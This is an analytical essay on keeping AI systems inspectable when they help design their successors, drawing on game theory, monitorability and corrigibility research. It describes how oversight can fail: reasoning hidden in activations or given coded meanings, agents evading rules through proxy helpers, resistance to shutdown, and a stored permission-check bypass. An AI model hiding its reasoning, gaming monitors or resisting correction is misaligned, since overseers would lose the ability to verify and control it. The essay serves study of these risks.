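# Keeping AI systems inspectable when they design their own successors

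## What is a legibility agreement, and why do successors put it at risk?

A legibility agreement is a commitment between rival states or companies to build and run only AI systems that the other side can inspect. Like the inspection terms of an arms control treaty, it gives each side stronger evidence about the other's systems than the other's word. Unlike missiles, AI systems help design their replacements, so an agreement that covers only today's systems can stop applying to the systems in use without anyone breaking it.

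Rivals have much to gain from promises that the other side can believe. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* draws on a standard theory of international relations, which holds that even states that all prefer peace find conflict hard to avoid because they have no reliable way to commit to peace. They also keep paying for arms races and forgo trade that firmer trust would allow. As governments hand more decisions to AI systems, a state's promises about its own conduct become in part promises about what its AI will do. The obvious way to check such a promise is to inspect the AI system.

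Inspecting a trained neural network reveals little about how it decides or what it aims to do. Developers do not write down how the system should decide. They write a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers, the network's weights, until the outputs score well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. The paper calls the distance between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it the interpretability gap, and warns that it may widen as models grow. No single weight can be read as an aim. If a state promises that its system has no plan to sabotage a rival's power grid, and hands over every weight as proof, the rival knows about as much as before.

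### When each side could read the other's code

Early writing on commitment between AIs mostly assumed that the systems would be legible to each other. According to Leskelä, AI safety discussions often pictured advanced AI as the product of a deep theory of intelligence, with an architecture elegant enough for any comparably intelligent agent to read. Two such systems could check each other's source code or let a trusted third party do it.

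Game theorists had a precise version of the idea, which starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), two players who cooperate get 2 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a variant in which each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code before choosing. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

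The simplest cooperative example, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots get 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program as far back as a 1984 paper by McAfee.

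CliqueBot is brittle because one extra space in the code ends the cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) replaced the comparison of texts with a search for proofs: a program cooperates if it can prove, from the other's code, that the other will cooperate. This tolerates differences in wording, and such a program never cooperates with a defector. A later variant, DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), searches only for proofs up to a fixed length. A 2022 result shows that two DupocBots cooperate if that limit is high enough, even though each seems to be stuck waiting for proof that the other will cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) builds on this result in a framework whose proofs a computer checks step by step.

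This is a legibility agreement in its purest form. Each side makes its restraint conditional on the other's, and cheating shows in the code.

Neural networks don't have readable code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that feeding one network's weights into another takes too much computation and has no clear meaning, because the weights are an unstructured and non-unique encoding of behaviour. Non-uniqueness alone makes CliqueBot fail, because reordering the units inside a layer, along with their connections, rearranges the weights without changing how the network behaves. The proof-searching programs also fail, because nobody can yet prove a statement such as "this system will honour the treaty" from the weights of a frontier model.

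Lin and colleagues get around the obstacle by having language models write strategies as ordinary source code that other language models can read. The method solves several small coordination games and a foraging task on a grid. Their experiments do not attempt the separate problem of moving a frontier system's judgement into such a program.

The early theory still holds as a matter of degree. Duclaux and colleagues replace the opponent's source code with a belief, a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might have submitted. The early theory's results return if the belief always identifies the true program, and the ordinary dilemma returns, with defection, if the belief stays the same whatever the opponent submits. In their experiments, greater transparency raised both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when successful strategies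 spread through a population. They see this as a warning because they are concerned about AI agents colluding against their overseers. For rival states, the result implies that each loss of legibility also removes some of the basis for mutual restraint. The games are tiny, so the direction of the effect probably carries over to real rivals better than its size.

### What an inspector can read today

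Inspectors have two main ways to examine a language model. One is to read its chain of thought, the text it writes while working out an answer. The other is to use interpretability tools to read its activations, or the numbers the network computes at each step.

The chain of thought is informative because of how the models are built. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which pass each fragment of text up through a fixed stack of layers. Information does not flow back down the stack, so if a late layer works out something that an early layer needs for the next stage, the model has to write it as text and read it in again. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any sufficiently long chain of reasoning must pass through the text at some point. People can usually follow that text, because models learn language from human writing and tend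 to use words as humans do. Models that misbehave in tests have often made this explicit in their reasoning, with phrases like "Let's hack".

The guarantee covers only reasoning that a model must write out because the task is too long for its layers alone. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this from reasoning that a model writes out by habit, a habit that can change. Reasoning short enough to fit inside the layers does not have to appear in the text, and some harmful acts need hardly any reasoning. Even on a hard task, the model may write out the innocent part of its reasoning while the incriminating part stays in the activations.

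Interpretability methods look inside a model for information that its text leaves out. One of the simpler tools, a linear probe, tests whether a model's activations carry a given concept. Taylor, first author of a May 2026 report on oversight from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government research body), notes that probes are starting to appear in production systems. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present a more ambitious tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words, and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried real information. Anthropic used the tool to help audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the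 activations suggested that the model believed it was being tested, though its written output did not mention this. A treaty inspector would badly want to know that, since a system that recognises an inspection may behave well only until the inspection ends.

These tools also miss a lot. Training directly rewards the autoencoders for accurate reconstruction, not for true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings by independent methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports the strongest evidence for narrow, well-defined behaviours, and a substantial gap between explaining one behaviour in GPT-2 Small, a small model from 2019, and explaining planning or deception in a frontier system. Two leading teams have stopped organising their work around closing that gap. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced in *A Pragmatic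 Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems, and Lindsey (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Negotiators should not count on researchers being able to read a network fully in time for the next generation of systems.

An inspector can also watch what a system does and what it sends to other systems. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists both as places to look, alongside activations and chain of thought. Taylor treats monitoring actions as a minimum for oversight that isn't sufficient by itself. For a treaty, it has the further problem that an action comes too late to test a promise about the future. After interviewing 25 experts, UK AISI judged that existing techniques largely work on today's systems but depend on properties, such as reasoning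 in text, that later systems may lack. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that by December many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour were weakening, some faster than UK AISI had anticipated.

All of these methods assume that the inspector has access to the system. Legibility is the degree to which an outsider can work out what a system is computing, and why, from its design and internal workings. Inspectability is legibility plus the access an inspector needs to use it. A state could build a highly legible system but deny inspectors access to it, or give them full access to a system that nobody can understand.

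Handing over a file of source code does not establish what code a machine is running, because that is a fact about the physical world. A contributor to *How could AIs see each other's source code*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, imagines attaching a debugger to the other side's processor, copying out its memory, reconstructing the program and then proving things about it, but calls the general problem hard and unsolved.

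### States A and B

Suppose two rival states, A and B, run AI systems called A1 and B1. Under their agreement, B's inspectors read A1's chain of thought, probe its activations and test its behaviour, and A's inspectors do the same with B1. Both systems pass. State A then uses A1 to develop a replacement, A2. A1 writes the training code, chooses among architectures and produces much of the training data.

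A2 is a successor, a system whose design, training or code an earlier AI system produced to a large extent. Each step in such a line is a generation, and B1 and B2 form a line of their own. What B's inspectors learned about reading A1 may or may not help them with A2, and the question comes up again at A3. Small risks add up along the line. If each handover preserved legibility with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others, the chance that it survived ten handovers would be about 60 per cent. (The figures are only an illustration.)

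Succession might also make systems better at commitment. Leskelä raises the possibility that very capable systems will understand the foundations of intelligence better than human researchers do and will rebuild themselves with compact, readable designs, especially if readability wins them better bargains. Early systems would then be bad at commitment, but their successors would be good at it. She sees two problems with this idea. A system could change something in the outside world before rebuilding itself, and inspectors of the rebuilt version would find nothing wrong. A compact design also might not be readable. Nobody knows yet whether legibility is reflectively stable, meaning that a legible system would build only legible successors. If it is not, the commitment between A and B can lapse in at least three ways.

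A2 may have an opaque architecture. Researchers have built models that do part of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of text (latent reasoning), and Korbak and colleagues warn that such models might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. The experts UK AISI interviewed disagree about whether such designs will become dominant. Taylor points out that current systems also store memories and exchange messages in text, and that future ones might use formats people find harder to interpret. This is the most obvious of the lapses. If B has access to the design, its inspectors will see at once that the text they used to read is gone.

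Alternatively, A2 keeps A1's architecture and still writes out its reasoning, but training has given the words hidden meanings. Training that rewards only correct final answers does nothing to keep the reasoning in plain English, and Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models trained on outcomes drifted away from it. Gibberish would at least alert B, but fluent sentences with changed meanings would not, and A2 would still comply with a treaty term requiring it to reason in text. This could happen without State A intending it, and its own engineers may be as unaware of it as B's inspectors. Korbak and colleagues think the habits that models pick up from human writing protect against this drift for now, but that protection looks weaker for a successor that learns more from outcomes and less from people.

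B's inspectors may also lose the ability to understand A2 even if its design stays entirely open. Leskelä observes that no human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain, and that after years of work people still mostly don't understand even the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. The comparison is a little unfair, because the worm's wiring diagram does not give the strengths of the connections, whereas B would have every weight. But A2 may be vastly larger than A1, and it may work with concepts that people do not have; UK AISI's experts disagree about how far that will happen and how much it would matter. In that case, A2 would be less legible than A1 even though State A had kept its word about the design, because legibility depends on the reader as well as the system. B could have its own AI, B2, inspect A2, and B2 may understand it where people cannot. But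 B's trust in A2 would then depend on its trust in B2, which is also a successor.

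## How much of a new AI system do AI systems already design?

State A's use of A1 to build A2 is close to how the leading AI companies already work. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code and, by the company's estimate, leads about a quarter of the research and development. People still decide what to build. Whether A2 stays legible depends on which parts of the job A1 does, because some parts affect legibility far more than others.

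### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) tracks the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the computing power goes. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

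The word "led" comes from a scale by Epoch AI, a research institute that had listed over sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, the levels run from no AI involvement, through assistance, collaboration and leadership, to full autonomy. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. At level 5, it needs no people. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90 per cent of the work Anthropic measured, but reached level 5 on none of it.

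Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them under 542 headings. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI took part, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. Claude was therefore grading its own share of the work, but a modest bias could hardly explain a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months if the method stayed the same. For a treaty, the larger weakness is that the percentage measures how much of the work Claude leads but not which work, so the 26 per cent could include all of the choices that affect legibility or none of them.

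The figures for code are higher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the code merged in May 2026 at more than 80 per cent, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's October securities filing put the share for September above 90 per cent. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

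Estimates of the real gain vary. Kwa (2026), of the nonprofit evaluator METR, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, even though coding is only part of the job. His calculation depends on standard economic assumptions and on the new code being as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median guess was a fourfold gain, which the company thinks is somewhat too high. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey as weak evidence, partly because people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August Risk Report that it did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

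METR then spent 11 weeks examining the question from inside the company. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. These figures measure how fast models improve, not how fast staff work. The pace of model improvement matters more to State B, because its inspectors have to learn to read each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

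OpenAI's account gives more detail on what people still do. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Kahn treats this as three days of research output, which is too generous, since an agent can spend a day on something useless. When agents completed a job lasting four to eight hours, a person had stepped in at least once in over half of the cases. High-level research planning was a minimal share of the work researchers handed over. OpenAI wrote that people still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". By March 2028, it wants to have an automated researcher that can set its own research questions.

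### Code, designs and the process of improvement

"AI is building AI" can mean that an AI system writes code for a design that people chose, chooses the design itself, or improves the process for choosing and testing designs. Two reviews of research on recursive self-improvement help distinguish these meanings.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, divide an agent into a foundation model and a harness, the surrounding software that handles memory, tools and workflow. The agent works in an environment, which includes the tasks it learns from. Whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes to these parts is the improver. They write one round of improvement as

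X(k+1) = I(k)( X(k); Φ(k) )

where X is the part under revision, Φ is the feedback, I is the improver and k counts the versions. When Claude writes code to a researcher's specification, it supplies labour inside I. When it picks the architecture or the training data, it is deciding what the next X will be. Recursion in the strict sense begins when X is the improver itself. Liu and colleagues stress that a run of better agents is no evidence of this, because a fixed procedure can keep turning out better agents without getting any better at doing so.

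Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" differently, to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. A system that built its successor alone, from a recipe that never changed, would meet Anthropic's definition but not the reviewers'. A system that rewrote its own improvement procedure with a person approving each change would meet only the reviewers' definition, since *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explicitly allows for human approval inside the loop. A treaty that banned "recursive self-improvement" without choosing between these definitions would leave one of these kinds of system unregulated.

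Pu and colleagues break each round into four stages: diagnosing a limitation, proposing revisions, evaluating them, and implementing the ones that pass. Claude does most of the implementation at Anthropic. It now also does some of the evaluation, since an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they are merged.

The evidence on proposals is more mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with the human's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time, and the best of April 2026 beat it 64 per cent of the time. Anthropic selected moments at which the human had chosen badly, so the increase is more informative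 than either percentage.

In another test, Claude-powered agents worked on the open safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Over about a week, two human researchers closed roughly 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

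AI does most of the coding, and it chooses designs within goals that people set. It carries out parts of the improvement process but doesn't yet control the whole process, though Pu and colleagues describe small research systems that already edit their own improvement procedures. Such edits are the biggest worry for a legibility agreement because they affect every later generation, while a bad design choice affects A2 and can be caught there. Pu and colleagues also warn that these edits may extend to the auditing and rollback procedures through which people would have noticed them.

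### The decisions that settle legibility

A successor's legibility depends largely on its architecture, its training signals, the format of its memory, and how its agents communicate. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI discloses who makes each of these design decisions, so outsiders have to infer it from the general division of labour.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows that division most clearly. In about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool, people made most of the planning decisions (what to do) and Claude made most of the execution decisions (how to do it). The sessions came from users of all kinds, but both companies describe their own research in much the same way. Even when people do the planning, decisions that affect a system's legibility can fall under execution. For example, a researcher who asks for agents that remember more between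 sessions has made a planning decision. How the agents store those memories is an execution decision, which a busy researcher may never check.

Architecture determines whether long reasoning has to pass through text. People probably have the most control over this decision, because a new architecture can be proven only in an expensive training run, and people decide what to scale up. But they base that choice on experiments, which Claude increasingly runs. What Claude is asked to optimize also matters. In one recurring test, Anthropic gives Claude the code that trains a small model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the correctness checks. Claude's average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. That target doesn't reward results that people can follow, and neither would an architecture search that scored only speed and accuracy.

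Training signals, the feedback that trains a model to repeat some outputs and not others, determine whether the reasoning text keeps its ordinary meaning. People and AI systems already share control of these signals. Liu and colleagues sort feedback by its source: people, the environment (such as whether a program ran), and other AI models acting as judges. They also describe a system called Absolute Zero, in which a model invents its own reasoning tasks and checks its answers by executing code. This shows that a person can design a reward scheme while models supply nearly all of the signal, though published research may not match practice inside the companies.

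Memory is part of the harness, and so part of the ordinary code that Claude mostly writes. Researchers have also trained models to decide what to store, update and retrieve. Today's systems keep their memories in text, as Taylor noted, so an inspector can read them. Revising a harness costs far less than retraining a frontier model, so fewer senior people are likely to see the change.

Of the design decisions, communication between agents is the one humans control least in daily use. Anthropic's agents delegate hours of work to other agents, and those in the supervision experiment shared their findings with one another as they worked. The agents choose what to write, though developers still choose the channel, which for now carries text.

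### Where people and inspectors can still intervene

The strongest remaining point of control is the decision to start, scale up or deploy a large training run. These runs are few and expensive, and at OpenAI, at least, people still make that decision. An inspector with access to the plans could see a change in architecture before the successor exists.

Companies are already discussing stopping at this point. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies adopt common limits and refuse to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits could be based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Loss is a single number, which suits a treaty. But as Kaplan notes, it does not depend on reinforcement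 learning, during which outcome-based rewards can make the reasoning text less like plain English. A1 and A2 could therefore have the same loss and differ greatly in legibility.

To check training signals, an inspector would need to see the rewards, the judge models and samples of reasoning from throughout training. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests how much a company will disclose. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which included metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, benchmark scores for internal models, and interviews with staff. Anthropic also plans to give embedded outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence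 METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". State B's inspectors would work for such a developer, so a neutral inspector who reports only a verdict looks much more feasible than a rival who reads the training records.

People can review changes to how agents store memories and exchange messages when the code is merged, but they are losing control of that step. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than staff can read it. A rule narrower than reviewing all code might still be workable, such as requiring a person to approve any change to agents' memory or communication, however small it looks.

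Once agents are running, almost all monitoring is automatic. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that its real-time monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. A later check flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review roughly the 50 most urgent. The real-time monitor checks for dangerous actions, which don't include an agent adopting a terser code for its notes.

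Nobody knows how long people will keep making the decisions they still make. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's automation figures that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. The trend he extends is based on Claude's own grading. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* offers contrary evidence. In November 2026 the institute tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own real work tasks, and none met its standard for an employee. Still, arms control talks can easily take longer than the year or so that Todd's projection allows. If A and B want a person to approve each new architecture, they should write that into the agreement while human approval is still normal practice.

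## Would a legible system choose to build a legible successor?

If people stop approving each new design, a successor's legibility will depend on how the current system chooses between designs. The current system's own legibility does little to ensure that its successor will be legible, because inspectors might understand the current system perfectly and find that it gives no weight to whether anyone can understand its successor.

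### Approving of a successor and insisting on one

A system is reflectively stable with respect to a property if it would build only successors that share that property. Arbital's *Reflective stability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, contrasts this with the weaker condition of reflective consistency, in which an agent approves of a successor like itself but may approve of other kinds too.

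The standard example is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected result is good enough. Suppose "good enough" means 80 points. The agent expects another satisficer to score 85 and a maximiser, which always takes the option with the highest expected score, to score 99. Both are above 80, so it would accept either as its successor. A maximiser would reject the satisficer, because it would expect it to score 14 points less than another maximiser. A line of satisficers can therefore become a line of maximisers at any handover, and after that it will not change back.

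Legibility can disappear in the same way. Suppose A1 is legible but judges successors only by performance. It could then accept either a legible or an opaque A2, and if it always picks the best performer, it will choose the opaque design whenever opacity brings even a small gain. The parallel is imperfect, because an opaque system that selects only for performance would return to legible designs if those started to work better. How long the loss lasts depends on whether the most capable designs tend to be opaque, which is a question about engineering rather than preferences.

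Reflective stability isn't good in itself. Arbital's example of a stable agent cares only about making paperclips, so it builds only successors that care about the same thing. Opacity could be stable too, since a system with something to hide from inspectors has a reason to build successors that also hide it.

### What legibility is worth to the builder

A1 could have three kinds of reason to prefer a legible A2. It might value legibility for its own sake. It might want the trust of others, which legibility helps to win. Or outsiders might impose legibility, through penalties or limits on what A1 can build.

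Penalties are the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose an opaque successor is worth 100 to the builder and a legible one 90, so that the legibility tax is 10. If inspectors detect an opaque successor, the builder loses 60. With a probability p of detection, the two choices are worth

opaque: 100 − 60p

legible: 90

The builder does better with the legible successor only if the probability of detection is greater than the tax divided by the penalty. Here the tax is 10 and the penalty is 60, so the probability must be greater than 1 in 6.

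| Legibility tax | Penalty if detected | Detection must be likelier than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 1 in 30 |
| 10 | 200 | 1 in 20 |
| 10 | 60 | 1 in 6 |
| 10 | 20 | 1 in 2 |
| 30 | 60 | 1 in 2 |
| 60 | 60 | no probability is enough |

Rivals can set the penalty but not the tax, which depends on the technology. If the tax rises from 10 to 30 between one generation and the next, an unchanged inspection regime that catches a quarter of violations stops deterring them.

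False alarms also weaken deterrence. If inspectors wrongly condemn a legible successor with probability f, that successor is worth 90 − 60f, and the builder prefers it only if p − f is more than 1 in 6. Inspectors who flag 30 per cent of opaque systems and 20 per cent of legible ones would not deter the builder from choosing an opaque one, even though 30 per cent is well above the original threshold. B must also be able to impose the penalty. If there is an even chance that an opaque A2 would put State A too far ahead for B to punish, the expected penalty halves and the original threshold rises to 1 in 3.

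All of this assumes that the builder counts the penalty. State A would suffer the sanctions, but A1 takes them into account only if its goals include State A's interests or its developers write the penalty into its objective. For a builder that pursues only a score, such as the speed of training code, the penalty is zero, so no rate of detection would change its choice.

The same arithmetic applies to trust, with a reward in place of the penalty. Suppose B offers a trade deal worth 30 to any system it judges legible. The offer favors a legible successor over an opaque one only to the extent that B can tell them apart. With a tax of 10, the legible successor comes out ahead only if its probability of being approved exceeds the opaque one's by more than 1/3. An opaque system that looks legible would do best, since it would collect both the 100 and the 30.

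A builder that values legibility for its own sake adds points to the legible successor's 90. If it adds more than 10, it chooses the legible successor even without inspection. If it adds only 4, the chance of detection must still exceed 1 in 10 for it to make that choice. A builder that would give up 15 points for legibility will choose the illegible successor when legibility means giving up 30, unless inspection makes up the difference. Only a builder that treats legibility as a fixed requirement would choose the legible successor no matter how many points it had to give up.

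### Why an agent would keep its goals, and when it would change them

The case for expecting A1 to pass on its values dates from 2007 and 2008. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes "drives", tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems will show unless their designers explicitly counteract them, including a drive to preserve their own goals. The transcript of Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books. It refuses a change that would make it want to burn them, because it judges the change by its current goals and its future self would destroy what it now cares about. The same reasoning applies to building a successor, which will act on its own goals long after the builder has lost control of it.

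The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument under the name "goal-content integrity." It covers only final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. An agent routinely drops subgoals, the things it wants as means, when it learns something new or its situation changes. If A1 values legibility for itself, it has a reason to build an A2 that values legibility too. But if A1 wants legibility only because it wins trust, it has a reason to preserve whatever goal it wanted the trust for, and legibility lasts only as long as it serves that goal.

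A system could value its own legibility as a final goal, as some people value their own honesty, without caring whether its successors are legible. It would then build an opaque A2 while remaining legible itself. For legibility to continue through later generations, A1 has to want its successors to be legible and to want the same of theirs. It also has to mean by "legible" what inspectors mean. If training has taught A1 to value text that a grader rates as clear, it will pass on a preference for text that looks clear.

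Omohundro also expected self-improving systems to become clearer about their own goals. Designers may at first leave the goals implicit in an algorithm. Today's language models are still at this stage. But a system that expects future versions to rewrite themselves has a reason to state its present goals explicitly, so that the rewriting serves them. This would help inspectors if they could read the statement, but the system would be writing it for its own next version and might use a notation that inspectors can't understand.

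Omohundro allowed three exceptions to goal preservation. Two are obscure: one involves an agent whose goals refer to the contents of its own goal system, and the other an agent that deletes part of its goals to save storage. He credits the third to Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict may gain by giving itself a desire for revenge even when it harms itself, then revealing this to its opponent, who now has reason to believe its threats. Bostrom's version also covers promises. An agent may miss out on good deals because partners doubt that it will keep its side, so it may adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others verify that it has done so, which requires that they be able to see its goals.

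*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes when it makes sense for an AI to change its own goals. The AI must expect the change to serve its current goals, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its goals at least partly. In the paper's example, a paperclip-making AI gives weight to human welfare so that its programmers will not switch it off. Realising that they may suspect it of pretending, it rewrites the code that determines its goals so that humans can understand it much more easily, without changing the goals themselves. No rule requires the AI to make its code legible, but it does so to make its promise believable.

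According to the paper, this incentive disappears for an agent far more powerful than everyone around it, which does not need to care how others treat it and has no reason to adjust its goals to suit them. Rivals A and B are in the intermediate position, where each still has to worry about the other but is also trying to get ahead. If A succeeds, A1 has less reason to build a readable A2 just when B most needs to read it. Later in the story, AIs in a coalition devote much of their growing resources to convincing the others, "falsely or not", that they are trustworthy. The paperclip-maker even searches itself for a hidden mechanism that its earlier self might have left to restore the old goals, and B's inspectors would have the same worry about A2.

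Imposed limits look weakest in this literature. Omohundro argued that if a self-modification would serve a system's goals, the system will treat any barrier to it as a problem to solve. A system designed to feel revulsion at changing its own code might build proxy agents to run the changed computations, or add an interpreted layer on top of its code and make the changes there. A1 could similarly evade a legibility rule by keeping its own reasoning readable and sending the hard parts to a helper that the rule does not mention. Omohundro's argument assumes a system that pursues its goals single-mindedly and well, and not every system that might build a successor is like that. But it shows that a treaty should cover whatever A1 delegates to, as well as A1 and A2.

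### Whether acceptance of shutdown passes to a successor

Researchers have studied a closely related problem in more detail. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators step in to correct it, even though rational agents by default have incentives to resist. They looked for a utility function (a rule that assigns a value to each outcome) that would make an agent shut down safely when someone presses a button. The agent must have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and it must pass the shutdown behaviour on to any new systems it builds. None of the proposals they examined met all these requirements.

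The requirements conflict with each other. Arbital's *Utility indifference* starts from an agent that has its normal preferences in worlds where nobody presses its shutdown button and prefers to be switched off in worlds where somebody does. Such an agent would write a shutdown function into its successors, and into its own code if it lacked one, because it wants to be shut down if the button is pressed. But it may also prefer one kind of world to the other, which would give it a reason to keep people from pressing the button or to press it itself.

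Utility indifference removes that reason by adding a top-up to the agent's payoff after a press, so that it expects to do equally well either way. Write N for the normal payoff and S for the payoff from shutting down:

payoff after a press = S + (expected N if nobody presses − expected S if somebody does)

When the agent averages over both cases, S cancels out, and the expected value of any plan is the expected N if nobody presses the button. The agent therefore plans as if nobody will ever press it. Suppose it can build a successor with a working shutdown function, worth 90 in normal operation, or one without, worth 91. It will build the one without. The agent itself still shuts down when told to, but the successors it builds may not.

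Designing a system to be indifferent to inspection creates the same problem. Developers have good reason to want this indifference, since a system that cares about the result of an inspection may try to manipulate it. But if the system (A1) expects to do equally well whether or not inspectors examine its successor (A2), it will design A2 as if nobody will look. Legibility has drawbacks in that case and no benefit, so indifference removes one of A1's reasons to make A2 legible.

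Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, is more hopeful. He argues that an agent that acts on its overseers' preferences will be corrigible if they want it to be. Overseers who want to stay in control will also want its successors to be corrigible, so a corrigible agent would want that too. He describes a broad basin of attraction in which a sufficiently corrigible agent tends to become more corrigible over time, so developers don't have to get corrigibility exactly right. Utility indifference adds one behaviour to an agent that otherwise does not care about it, while Christiano's agent has a general motive that produces the behaviour and is more likely to cover successors. Some researchers who accept that such a basin exists doubt that training systems to satisfy people's immediate preferences would make them corrigible enough to be in it.

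For a legibility agreement, Christiano's argument is less reassuring to State B than to State A. A1's overseers work for State A. If they want to understand A2, a corrigible A1 will help make A2 legible to them, which might also help B's inspectors. But if State A decides it would rather have an opaque A2, a corrigible A1 will build one. B would therefore want A1 to be committed to building legible successors even against State A's instructions. That commitment is closer to the opposite of corrigibility, and few developers would be comfortable building it into a system.

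### What self-modifying agents have kept and lost

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 have tested self-modifying agents, though mostly for safeguards other than legibility. The agents in them propose changes, and a score largely determines which changes last, whereas the theory imagines an agent that weighs up possible successors. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in terms of variation, selection and inheritance. It gives the hypothetical example of two coding agents that find the same way to bypass a permission check. One uses it once and stores nothing, so later generations don't inherit it. The other gets a high score, stores the bypass as a reusable skill and applies it in later work, and a model trained on that work may learn it too.

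*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known of these systems. The system starts with a single coding agent and revises the agent's harness but not its language model. In each round, an agent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The modified agent joins an archive from which the system picks later parents, favouring high scorers with few offspring. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairs to real software, up from 20 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

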